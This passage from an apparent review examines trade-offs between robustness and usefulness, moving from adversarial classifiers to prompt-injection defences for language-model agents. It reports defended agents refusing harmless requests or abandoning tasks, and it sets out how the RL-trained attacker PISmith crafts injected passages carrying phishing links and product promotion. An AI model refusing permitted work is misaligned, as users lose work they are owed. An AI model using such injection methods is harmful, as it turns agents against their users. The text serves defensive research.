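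Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If δ is the share of clean examples it gets wrong, then

accuracy under attack ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) × δ = 19δ

A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can therefore be right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack. At 96 per cent clean accuracy, the limit is 76 per cent.

Under attack, the strong clue is right and the weak clues point the other way in 95 per cent of cases. The clues also disagree without an attack, in the 5 per cent of cases where the strong clue is wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, so answering correctly in one means answering wrongly in the other.

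The theorem covers classifiers of any size and assumes unlimited data. Scale could widen the gap, because more weak clues bring ordinary accuracy closer to 100 per cent while the robust classifier stays at 95. But Tsipras and colleagues designed the task so that no clue safe from an attacker would raise the robust classifier's accuracy. They acknowledge that real tasks may allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, as people may be.

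Their experiments on images also suggest a limit to the gains from robust training. With few training images of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images because the attacked images served as extra data. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank, and adversarially trained networks eventually became less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. At larger scale, gains like the one on Humanoid may therefore disappear along with some of the losses.

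Part of the measured cost may not matter in practice. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points out that high accuracy often depends on shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but can break when conditions change. A robust model that avoids shortcuts scores lower on a clean test drawn from the same data, where they still work, but might do better after deployment.

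### What language-model agents lose

An instruction in a tool result works much like one of the weak clues. When there is no attacker, the instructions in a test's documents are genuine, so an agent scores well by following them. An attacker can exploit this habit, but training the agent not to follow such instructions may also lead it to refuse harmless requests, ignore genuine instructions or leave tasks unfinished.

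The more jailbreak-resistant of two MAGIC defenders also refused more harmless requests. The instruction hierarchy can also make an agent ignore genuine instructions. An agent that disregards every instruction in a web page, as Wallace and colleagues trained their model to do, cannot follow an online guide when a user asks it to install a program.

Whether an agent abandons tasks depends partly on its reward. CoER gives 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for obeying the attacker. Suppose the agent will finish the task unless an injection hijacks it, which happens with probability h. The average reward for continuing is 1 − 2h, so giving up, which scores −0.2, is better only if h is above 60 per cent. With no penalty for failing safely, the threshold would drop to 50 per cent. ARLAS penalises an unfinished task as heavily as a leak, which removes the incentive to give up.

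Testers can miss this loss of performance if they measure task success only without an attack. *IPIGuard* (2025) follows AgentDojo in also measuring task success under attack. An agent that stops whenever it detects an injection could score perfectly without attacks and still fail to finish the user's task whenever an attacker is present.

### When the task depends on what a tool returns

Many benchmarks understate how much ordinary performance defences sacrifice, because the user's request already determines what the agent should do. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues note that such tasks favour defences that isolate or discard the contents of tool results. They classify 28 of 41 published defences, including CaMeL, as supporting only such tasks, and another five as needing a person's help with anything else. Only six can single out a hostile passage or its individual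 tokens. Eight reject the agent's entire context, so one planted sentence could make the user lose everything else in an email.

Real requests often require an agent to decide what to do from context, such as by following a configuration file or acting differently depending on whether a message confirms a booking. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of task like these and tested eight defences on it. None combined strong protection, high task success and short delays. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions either refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks or needed up to three times the computation of an undefended agent. Defences that only filter or rewrite text needed less computation but failed against sophisticated attacks.

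*ARGUS* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark, AgentLure, with 40 tasks set in a bank, a travel service, an office suite and Slack. Each request leaves out details that the agent must find before it can choose an action. The attacks are written to fit that context, so discarding everything suspicious is a poor solution.

A simple bound shows why these tasks create a real conflict. Suppose the agent decides whether to follow an instruction using only what it can see. Then, on average,

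(share of genuine instructions followed) − (share of hostile instructions followed) ≤ D

where D is the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between what the agent sees in genuine and hostile cases. If D is 0.9, an agent that follows 98 per cent of genuine instructions must also follow at least 8 per cent of hostile ones.

A larger model can approach this limit by noticing subtler differences, but it cannot exceed it. Attackers can also lower D by copying genuine messages. At D = 0, the bound becomes Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's result, in which the agent treats a fraudulent refund claim the same as a real one. Giving the agent more information, such as a verified sender or a confirmation from the user, raises D but takes time and interrupts the user.

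### PISmith

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness and resistance to a trained attacker on the same model. The attacker, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, reads the user's request, a document and a malicious goal, then writes a passage to insert into the document. It learns about the target model only from the target's replies. GRPO updates the attacker's weights, with a reward of 1 if the target carries out the malicious goal and 0 otherwise.

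Against a strong defence, nearly every attempt earns 0. Ordinary GRPO then tends to copy the few passages that worked and stop exploring. Even if exploration continues, the many failures drown out the rare successes. PISmith adds a bonus for varied output, which applies only when variety falls below a set level and is largest while successes are rare. It also multiplies the training signal from each success by

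1 + (m − 1) × (τ − r) / τ

Here r is the current success rate, τ is the rate above which the multiplier stays at 1, and m is the largest multiplier. If m is 5 and r is half of τ, each success counts three times as much as usual.

Yin and colleagues trained the attacker, PISmith, on 100 question-answering examples and tested it on 13 datasets, some of which involved retrieved or very long documents. Its malicious goals included inserting phishing links and promoting products. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a single PISmith passage succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48 per cent for RL-Hammer, 21 per cent for the best search method and at most 7 per cent for fixed templates. Removing the variety bonus cut PISmith's rate to 9 per cent, and removing only the extra weight on successes cut it to 57 per cent.

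To compare robustness with usefulness, they protected the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in seven ways:

- Sandwich and Instructional add defensive text to the prompt.
- PromptArmor and DataFilter try to remove injections from the document.
- PIGuard, PromptGuard and DataSentinel try to detect documents that contain injections.

None of the defences tested against PISmith both preserved the model's accuracy when there was no attack and kept PISmith's success rate low. Those that preserved accuracy were easy to break, while those that resisted better also blocked harmless text, so the model lost much of its accuracy.

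Yin and colleagues conclude that current defences cannot both keep a model useful and withstand adaptive attacks. Their results support this for seven defences on one small model, but do not prove that every defence must have this trade-off. Part of the loss comes from detector errors. If a detector wrongly discards a fifth of harmless documents, the model loses about a fifth of the correct answers that depend on them. With a more accurate detector, it would lose fewer.

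When trained against agents on AgentDojo, the attacker PISmith succeeded on a single attempt 62 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 24 per cent against GPT-5-nano. Adding more varied tasks to its training raised the GPT-5-nano figure to 52 per cent. The AgentDojo experiments excluded Meta-SecAlign-8B because it was too poor at agent tasks, but this does not show that its defence caused the problem, since an undefended model of that size might struggle too.

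### Agents trained against a learning attacker

None of the seven defences trained the protected model itself against an attacker that learns. Methods that do so have shown smaller losses in ordinary performance. ARLAS, for example, slightly raised Gemma3 12B's task success on AgentDojo, though its gain in robustness was also small.

GPT-5.6 is the most important case because of its scale. Yin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that training on GPT-Red's attacks caused no measurable loss of general ability. But other improvements in GPT-5.6 could hide a loss. Measuring it would require comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained in the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks, using tests that include tasks where the agent has to follow instructions in a document.
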